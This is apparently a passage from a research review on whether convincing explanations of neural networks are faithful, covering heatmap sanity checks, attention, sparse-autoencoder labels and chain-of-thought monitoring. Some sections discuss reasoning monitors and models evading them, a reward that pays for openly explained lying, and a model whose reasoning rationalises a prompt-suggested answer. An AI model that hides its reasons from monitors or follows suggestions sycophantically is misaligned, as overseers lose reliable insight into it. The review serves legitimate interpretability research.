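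The main score can overstate a monitor's performance, because a model may show the target behaviour for other reasons. Suppose it picks a suggested answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 40% without. The suggestion caused at least half of the picks made with it. If the monitor flags 60% of all those picks, it may have caught every pick that the suggestion caused or only 20% of them. Fu and colleagues therefore computed a second score from the lower bound, and it rose in 26 of the 27 combinations. They say that neither score establishes that the reasoning became more faithful.

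The reward can also favor lying over honesty. When the addition is a reason to lie, a model that lies and explains why earns 4, while one that stays honest earns 0. This may be acceptable for an experiment on disclosure, but a developer who used the table unchanged in ordinary training would be rewarding open deception.

### Predicting behaviour or pleasing a reader

A heatmap penalty compares the explanation with an expert's mask, not with the model's behaviour, so training can reduce the penalty by changing the heatmap alone. Anwar and colleagues compare the reasoning with the model's own output, so a pleasant text that reveals nothing about the output gets no reward. This removes the most direct incentive to write for a reader's taste.

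Training for mutual information doesn't guarantee that an explanation gives the true causes of an output. Imagine a language model that diagnoses pneumonia from the metal marker on X-rays. It might write "the lower left lung looks cloudy" before every diagnosis of pneumonia and "the lungs look clear" before every other. A radiologist would like these sentences, and they would predict the diagnosis as well as an accurate remark about the marker would, so the training would have no reason to favor the accurate remark. The method suits faults in the output itself. Anwar and colleagues' repair experiments dealt with faults of this kind, such as a program written only to pass the tests or a response that denies a defect. Relying on the marker is a fault in the reasons for the diagnosis, and the diagnosis itself may look normal.

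Fu and colleagues reward statements about reasons, but the judge checks only whether the statement is there, not whether it is true. An explanation that credits the suggestion still scores 4 even if the model would have given the same answer without it. A stricter method would run the task both ways and reward an explanation only if it correctly predicted whether removing the suggestion, or painting over the marker, would change the answer. An explanation that pleased the reader but predicted wrongly would then receive no reward. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that trains models on such counterfactual predictions, so far only for questions with two possible answers.

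Someone who holds Mowshowitz's position could accept all these results and still refuse to train on reasoning. The experimenters could use hidden tests and planted cues to check whether behaviour had really improved, but a developer facing an unknown fault has neither. Anwar and colleagues' best answer is that leaving reasoning alone doesn't keep it monitorable, since their brief-reasoning model lost monitorability even though no monitor was used in its training. They leave open whether their gains would survive further training or hold up against a model actively trying to evade monitoring, and Fu and colleagues did not test models told to conceal their reasons.

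## Do convincing heatmaps and attention patterns show what a model used?

The four views first disagree on a factual question, whether explanations that convince people are usually faithful. If they are, developers who choose explanations by appearance will mostly end up with faithful ones. If appearance and faithfulness are unrelated, choosing this way won't help developers find faithful explanations and will leave them overconfident. Researchers have tested this for heatmaps by damaging networks to see whether the heatmaps change, and by planting faults for people to find.

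### Scrambling the network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any picture that explains the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made heatmaps for a trained image classifier, then randomised its layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. They made new heatmaps at each step. They also randomised single layers on their own. They ran the tests on Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier at the time, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

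In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network learned nothing about what digits or clothes look like and can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Calculation | Heatmap after the weights became random |
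|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Gradients combined with the activity of the last convolutional layer | Changed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed along a path from a blank image, times the pixel's difference from blank | Object still visible, but positive and negative values no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient calculation that discards negative values at every layer | Almost the same |
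| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost the same |

A heatmap made with integrated gradients can look similar to a person even when a measurement shows that it has changed. In a heatmap of a bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after researchers randomised several blocks of the model's layers. The ranking of pixels by size of importance also stayed similar. But when the researchers included whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

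This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. With a black image as the blank, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does, and a bright pixel gets a large score unless its gradient is tiny. A white metal marker on a dark X-ray may therefore stand out in the heatmap even if the network barely uses it.

Guided backpropagation did worse, because with shuffled labels its heatmaps changed somewhat but still covered parts of the digit that a reader would find sensible. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that choosing an explanation method by visual inspection alone "can favor methods that may provide compelling pictures" but that respond to neither the model nor the data.

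### How a random network produces a sharp picture

An edge detector traces sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model, yet its output looks much like a guided backpropagation heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues explained part of the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. That pattern stays the same across an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too, even if the filter is random.

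Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, went further and proved that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input. They considered a network with one layer of many random filters. For a small patch *y* of the image, the heatmap is proportional to

Σ *h*(*V*) × *w*, summed over the filters *w* that respond to *y*

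where *V* is the weight connecting a filter to the class in question. A filter responds when it resembles the patch more than it resembles the patch's negative, so the average of all responding filters looks like the patch. In the ordinary gradient, *h* leaves *V* alone. Positive and negative values of *V* are then equally common, the filters cancel out and the result is noise. In guided backpropagation, *h* sets negative values to zero. Nothing cancels, and the sum approximates the patch itself, whichever class the developer asked about. For filters of a common size, about a thousand are enough for a close approximation.

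The proof covers random weights, but Nie and colleagues also tested a trained network, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient heatmap changed greatly when they computed it for other classes, while the guided backpropagation heatmap hardly changed. Trained filters do not respond to some patches, and those patches disappear from the guided backpropagation heatmap. That heatmap may therefore still carry information about what the network responds to, but it carries much less about why the network classified the photograph as "tabby" rather than as another class.

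So the step that made these heatmaps sharp also removed most of their connection to the model's decision. People who chose the method for its sharpness were choosing a less faithful one in that respect, and the sharpness still appealed to people after the 2018 results. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of guided backpropagation and describes its heatmap as "clearer than the gradient", though it also lists showing only positive evidence as an advantage.

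### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the original sanity checks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good heatmap of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit because nothing else is in the image, so the two heatmaps can match even if the method is not at fault.

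They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should rely on one part of the image more than an untrained network would. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients highlighted both halves for untrained networks but only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but the researchers knew what each heatmap should highlight, which a developer usually doesn't. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful heatmap must depend on the model, but they worry that so many methods pass the test on fair tasks that it can't help anyone choose between them.

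Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Researchers often measure the change with structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how alike two pictures look. Leaving out a term for brightness and some small constants, the score for two heatmaps A and B is

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance of A + variance of B)

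Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so they count as fully different under the test. Adding noise to a method's heatmaps can therefore improve its result, and gradients in deep networks are already noisy.

The second problem is that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers working. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, random weights above them give the less active group at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to the next unit. Strongly active regions therefore keep their influence, and a faithful heatmap should keep showing them. In one network with skip connections, which copy activity past a layer, randomising a layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a large change in the heatmap would have been a mistake.

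Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat ordinary and integrated gradients on a different test. They blurred the 30 patches that each method scored highest, across 1,000 photographs, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier failures, because most of these photographs show one large object. A heatmap that redraws the object's outline may therefore mark many patches the network needs without revealing much about the network. Still, the result is evidence against rejecting the method based on the randomisation test alone.

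By 2026, researchers mostly treated randomisation tests as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test as a supplementary check, citing its shortcomings, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of criticism by Binder and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, combines randomisation with deletion tests, which remove the inputs a heatmap marks as important and measure how the output changes.

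Deletion tests are not a reliable way to judge explanations either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the outcome depends on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them and which class's confidence the researcher measures. In an experiment by Wang and Wang, masking pixels in random order reduced VGG-16's accuracy faster than masking them in the order GradCAM gave, so a random heatmap scored better than GradCAM's.

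The 2018 networks are small and old by current standards, but larger ones haven't solved the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably do better on localisation. Localisation means that the heat falls on the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Can people find planted faults?

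A heatmap may contain the right information without helping anyone find a fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) measured both the information in heatmaps and their usefulness for finding faults. The researchers trained a network on images where every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of bamboo. The network could then sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the scenery. Heatmaps from 15 methods largely showed this reliance on the background. Compared with an ideal heatmap that marked only the background, those from 13 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) score between 0.44 and 0.70, where two random images score close to 0.

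Wrong training labels were much harder to see. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with one from a network that had learned the correct label. Similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have seen little difference.

In the same study, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were as follows.

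| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the background model said that the heatmap hadn't highlighted the part they expected. Two of the three kinds of heatmap were also associated with lower ratings, so the heatmaps had some effect. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, citing its predictions rather than its heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves. Someone who can't read an X-ray couldn't check a model's predictions about it in the same way.

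### Faults that nobody is looking for

In that experiment the researchers knew where the fault was and checked whether the heatmaps showed it, but a developer usually doesn't know where the fault is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the cue did so less than 10% of the time.

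The hospital tag is close to the X-ray developer's metal marker. The next table gives the similarity between real heatmaps of images containing the tag and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag.

| Heatmap | Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation | Uses the tag | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
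| Guided backpropagation | Ignores the tag | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation showed the tag most clearly when the network used it, but it also showed the tag when the network didn't. Gradient heatmaps of dog photographs resembled the tag more for the network that didn't use it than for the one that did. So the bright corner that started the X-ray developer's search could have been a false alarm. After painting over the marker, the developer would see a cleaner heatmap and might think the repair had fixed a fault that never existed.

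A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, and can also miss the fault that way. On such images of hands, the guided backpropagation heatmaps of the faulty and the sound network had a similarity of 0.75, which is close enough to hide the fault. For gradients, the similarity was only 0.37. The study counts this as a failure to reveal the fault too, which seems right, though the low score is hard to interpret because noisy heatmaps of two sound networks might differ just as much. A difference alone also doesn't tell the developer what is wrong. When the cue was a blurred background, the heatmaps revealed it poorly even to someone who knew about it.

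For the human part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated models on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and some saw only the predictions. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as "tag", affects a class, or the training images that had most influenced the model. The medians were:

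| Participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. The heatmaps did make people hesitate, since their median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, while people without explanations gave both a median of 4. In a real project, such hesitation might lead to a better test. With a warning, heatmap users' medians were the same, and only the TCAV users rejected the faulty model. TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept first. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using heatmaps to confirm a specific, visible suspicion, with images that contain the cue and the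 class it points to.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because explanations of sound and faulty models can differ measurably without a person noticing or understanding the difference.

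Data scientists have similar trouble with charts of tabular data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems with their data and models, then planted those problems in census data on income. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model of the data, five using SHAP and six using a model simple enough to plot directly. One planted fault gave 10% of the high earners an age of 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 found this fault, even though the researchers asked them about the relationship between age and income. Only one noticed that three job categories all meant "federal employee". Ten realised that a model of incomes in 1994 might not suit the present, but the wording of that question had made the answer nearly obvious.

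Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious or when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, though more experienced participants did so less. People who accept nonsense may find any chart from a respected tool convincing. They aren't choosing faithful explanations or judging carefully which ones are plausible.

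### The dispute about attention

Attention weights seem to have an advantage over heatmaps, because the model really uses them in its calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether they also show which words were responsible for an output. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, a design that reads a text in both directions and that transformers have since largely replaced. The model computes an internal state for each word and combines the states into

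summary = Σ (attention weight of a word × state of that word)

and predicts from the summary. If high weights mark the important words, they should agree with other measures of importance, and moving them to other words should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace found weak agreement when they compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation. The average τ between the attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with attention was similarly low when words were ranked by how much deleting each one changed the output.

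The researchers tested whether the attention weights mattered by shuffling them among the words and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The output often barely changed. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". The search found weights that put it on "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. A developer shown the second pattern would have had a much less convincing explanation of the same prediction.

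A likely reason is that a BiLSTM's state for each word already contains information from the surrounding words. The state for "was" can reflect the hostility of the whole sentence. In simpler models that process each word separately, attention agreed much better with gradients, from 0.48 to 0.84. Developers should therefore trust attention less when a model mixes more information between words before applying it.

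Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that shuffling is the wrong test because a model learns its attention together with its other weights, so changing the attention afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. Jain and Wallace also chose new attention weights separately for every text, which allows far more freedom than a single model has. They gave no baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary trained models, so nobody could tell how unusual their alternative attention weights were.

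Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to minimise, in simplified form,

difference from the first model's predictions − λ × difference from its attention

This model has to find one set of weights that works for all the texts. According to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), such models can reach similar outputs on classification tasks with very different attention. But in that study, the same training didn't produce different attention patterns for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that requiring the second model to copy the first one's predictions, mistakes included, pushes it towards similar attention. It adds that very different attention might be another good explanation, since a text can contain several sufficient reasons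 for a label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this last possibility, and claim only that attention can provide an explanation, not the only one. That is reasonable, but a developer looking for faults needs more. If a model has two sufficient reasons for an answer, one good and one bad, an attention map showing only the good one is accurate but doesn't reveal the bad one. The developer would have to delete the words the map marks and check whether the prediction changes.

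These experiments used models with a single layer of attention. Current transformers have many layers, and each mixes information between positions before passing it to the next, so the problem with BiLSTM states applies to them too. In the film-review classifiers trained by Ferreira and colleagues, for example, attention in the top layer looked tidy while lower layers used other words.

### When looks and faithfulness go together

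Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, make the best case for expecting convincing explanations to be faithful. They compared six explanation methods on BERT and RoBERTa, transformers from 2018 and 2019 that are small by current standards. To measure plausibility, they used GPT-4 in place of a human expert to rank words by how much they supported a label, then compared its ranking with each method's. On samples of the texts, GPT-4's rankings correlated with a researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86.

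To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked words and recorded how much the model's log probability for its prediction fell. The results below are for classifying newsgroup posts by topic.

| Source of the ranking | Fall for BERT | Fall for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5.97 | 5.47 |
| LIME | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.27 | 3.43 |
| Attention weights | 2.23 | 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 1.17 | 1.24 |
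| Integrated gradients | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.63 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 had the text and the label but no information about BERT's workings, so its choices amount to a sensible reader's guess. Yet they identified words that BERT's prediction depended on better than gradients or attention did. The fall of 3.27 in the GPT-4 row leaves BERT with about 4% of its original probability. On this evidence, a developer who chose the explanation that matched a reader's expectations would often have picked a more faithful method.

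When Lu and Ma compared the methods directly with GPT-4, they found only weak correlations over the full rankings. Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on two datasets, a result the paper stresses, but the texts there averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four would overlap by roughly 45% to 55%. Shapley values and LIME also work by altering the input and watching the output, much as the faithfulness test does, which gives them an advantage over the other methods.

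More importantly, nobody had planted a fault in these models. They were more than 90% accurate on the two datasets of short texts, and a model that uses sensible words has faithful explanations that look sensible. Wang and Wang made a faithful explanation look wrong without changing the model's predictions. They took a simple digit classifier whose workings can be read off its weights, and gave the top-left pixel the same large weight for every digit. That raised all ten scores equally, so the predictions and the 79.5% accuracy stayed the same. They then scored the exact explanation by how often its brightest pixel fell on the digit, a common test called the Pointing Game. The score dropped from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was as accurate as before. The example is somewhat unfair, because a pixel that raises every digit's score equally doesn't affect which digit the model picks.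 But a developer who judged explanations by this test would prefer an edge detector, because its brightest pixel always falls on the digit.

Plausibility is therefore a reasonable guide to faithfulness when a model already works the way people expect. The X-ray developer opened the heatmap because the network might not work that way. Heat on the lung adds modest support for the view that the network relies on the lung if it also does well on images from a third hospital, but is very weak evidence if the developer has no such images.

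## Do convincing feature labels and written reasoning show what a model used?

Feature labels and written reasoning are easier to read than heatmaps because they are already in words. The label "mentions of Paris" is clear, whereas a bright patch on a lung could mean several things. But a clear explanation can still misrepresent what the model used. A label may misdescribe its feature, or it may correctly describe a feature that plays no part in the model's answers. Written reasoning may make good sense even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

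### How developers make and score a label

At one layer of a language model, the activity at each position in a text is a long list of numbers, *x*. The second network that usually supplies the features is called a sparse autoencoder, and it learns to approximate *x* as a weighted sum of directions:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is active. The standard version learns the features by minimising

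squared error of the approximation + λ × sum of the *z* values

The second term keeps most of the *z* values at zero. Neither term rewards a feature for meaning anything to a person, so someone has to check afterwards whether it does.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this with a version of the labelling pipeline that Paulo and colleagues describe. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly, then used the label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the 100 texts activated it and the other half were random texts that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

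A label that merely looks right can score well, because the label writer sees only the strongest examples and random texts make the test easy. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "development" and its label is "economic growth". If all 50 activating texts fit the label and so do 5 of the 50 random ones, the label scores 0.95. But if the feature is active in one text in 1,000, and a tenth of all other texts fit the label, only about 1% of the texts that fit the label activate the feature.

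Someone also chooses which features to display, and a larger dictionary gives them more to choose from. Suppose a meaningless feature has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing top examples that all seem to be about deception. A dictionary of 2,304 such features, one for each number in Gemma's activity, has a 21% chance of containing at least one. With 73,728 features, the chance is over 99.9%, and we would expect about seven. A developer who searched the larger dictionary for "deception" would probably find a matching feature even if the model had no such concept.

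### Patterns along random directions

Researchers were reading top examples before sparse autoencoders became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of sentences through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a tidy label for the neuron, but that label would have depended on which collection they used.

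Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) but for only 4 of 29 random selections (14%). They also found one for 27 of 33 random directions (82%). A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and there is no reason to think BERT uses it for anything.

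Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the collection. The neurons they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

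Some directions did have a more general meaning. For 3.0% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent along the neuron's direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice the rate expected if the two collections were unrelated. Testing a label on several datasets, as recommended, can therefore remove many false labels with little effort, though some remain.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

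The random directions came from a trained model, so the patterns could still reflect what BERT had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself, as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

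For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and test the labels. In the main test, Llama used the label to judge whether the marked words in a text had activated the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is again chance. The largest Pythia model gave these results.

| Version of the model | What remains from training | Label scores |
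|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Above chance |
| Random weights with trained word vectors | The word vectors | Overlap with the trained model |
| All weights random | Only the general scale of the weights | Overlap with the trained model |
| Model before training | Nothing | Overlap with the trained model |
| Trained, but with a new random vector each time a word appears | Everything except the words' identities | Near chance |

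The last row suggests why random models do so well. A random network responds in much the same way each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers" or "trainers". The autoencoder can't do this if the word looks different every time. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The label scores didn't reflect this difference.

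A label can also make a simple feature look sophisticated. In one fully randomised network, a feature's top examples were "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone reading only the label would conclude that the random network represented a concept of authority.

The gap in label scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in transformers with a single layer. But developers' models are much larger, so these results offer them little reassurance. The label scores also stayed about the same when Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with very few features, even though these autoencoders approximated the model's activity clearly less well.

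Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, and the labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because training still had plenty of room to improve the directions. A direction counted as close if its cosine similarity to the starting point was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

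A label describes when a feature is active, and the part of the autoencoder that determines this was also fully trained in that version. When the researchers fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score does reflect some of what the autoencoder has learned.

Their test with known true features is stronger evidence. They built artificial activity from 3,200 features, some far more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. Real features are correlated in ways the artificial ones were not, so these percentages may not apply to real models. But if autoencoders trained on real models also miss rare features, a developer looking for a rare fault could read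 thousands of accurate labels without finding it.

### Comparing a result with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported that some locations in its brain responded to the emotions shown, because it had tested a great many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods produce similar results when researchers apply them to random networks. It proposes that researchers run the same method on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies, then calculate

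*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do as well as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The paper tries this with probes on BERT. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words, but finding it there is poor evidence of what training added.

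*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass it equally well. For example, if every text used to test the feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando examined is both in informal French and about fixing a technical problem, a label for the language and a label for the topic will get the same score, and more texts of the same kind won't distinguish them. New prompts that fit only one of the labels are a better test.

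A label that predicts activation can still be useful, because knowing when a feature is active may be enough to find relevant texts or flag a topic. Heap and colleagues also found features in trained models that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. They don't claim that autoencoders learn no more from a trained model than from a random one. But the score doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the feature.

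Developers can test that by changing the feature and watching the output. One such test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In this test, too, Korznikov and colleagues got almost the same result from partly random autoencoders (0.73) as from fully trained ones (0.72). A successful edit shows that a developer can control the model through those features, but not that the model's own computation is divided up as the labels suggest.

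### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes the chain of thought before an answer from free-text rationales that justify the answer. Readers find a chain of thought convincing if its steps seem to lead to the answer. Readers of a rationale written afterwards mostly judge whether facts about the subject support the answer well, and that judgement could be correct even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

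A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it, and reasoning written before the answer may not have either. Anwar and colleagues describe reasoning text as something a model learns to write because it helps produce a rewarded output, which it can do without being a full account. They therefore separately rate how easily a person can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Experiments can directly measure how much the answer depends on the text.

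### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's reasoning affected its answer. They cut the reasoning off at a given step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

share of runs reaching the original answer with the step included − share without it

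The second share comes from runs that start just before the step, so the model can write something else in its place. A step counts as consequential if the researchers are at least 95% sure that it raises or lowers the probability by more than 0.1.

While solving a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences look like sensible self-checks, so a reader would have little reason to treat them differently.

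Du and colleagues used language models as judges to find out whether a reader could tell such steps apart. The main test used reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on problems from standard mathematics benchmarks. Fewer than 2% of the steps were consequential. The judges rated the importance of every step from the text, and the larger judges did better than chance. But on a measure that accounts for both missed steps and false alarms, even the best judge scored only a ninth of the noise ceiling. The ceiling is the score from using half of the repeated runs to predict the result of the other half, so it allows for measurement error.

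The researchers also trained models, called critics, specifically for this task. The table gives the share of consequential steps among the 0.5% that the critics ranked highest.

| Model's final answer | Chance | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | About 2% | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | About 2% | 8–16% | 72% |

For wrong answers, the critics' top choices were about as good as the measurements allow, though precision fell quickly for lower-ranked choices. Some of this success may have been easy to achieve, because the consequential step is often the one where the model states its wrong answer, and pointing to that step reveals little about why the model went wrong. For correct answers, the critics mostly chose steps that made no measurable difference. Developers are working with correct answers when they read successful solutions to check that the model succeeds for good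 reasons.

These results concern language models reading the text, and people might do better or worse. The measure also gives a score of zero to steps that the model would have written anyway. In the earlier example about eggs, the answer depends on multiplying three by twelve, but that step scores zero if the model does it in every run. A low score means that the outcome wasn't decided at that step, though the reasoning there may still be true and necessary. Du and colleagues found that readers can rarely tell from the text where the outcome was decided.

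Often the outcome was fairly clear before the reasoning began. The researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode off and on, and counted the responses in which the correct answer was the likely outcome from the first step to the last. The share was 24% with the mode off and 61% with it on, and this increase accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Even in long-reasoning mode, the model had settled on a wrong answer from the start in only about 12% of cases. A reader is therefore more likely to learn from the text how an error developed than how a success did.

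In a further experiment, the same model's reasoning had less influence on its answer when the prompt suggested one, even though the reasoning still came first. The model judged 100 personal stories in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. It judged that the narrator was not in the wrong 95% of the time when the prompt suggested this, compared with 37% without the suggestion. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the responses to the suggestion, the reasoning was closer to a rationale for the answer than to a process that produced it. Readers could not have told this from the reasoning's position before the answer.

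### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

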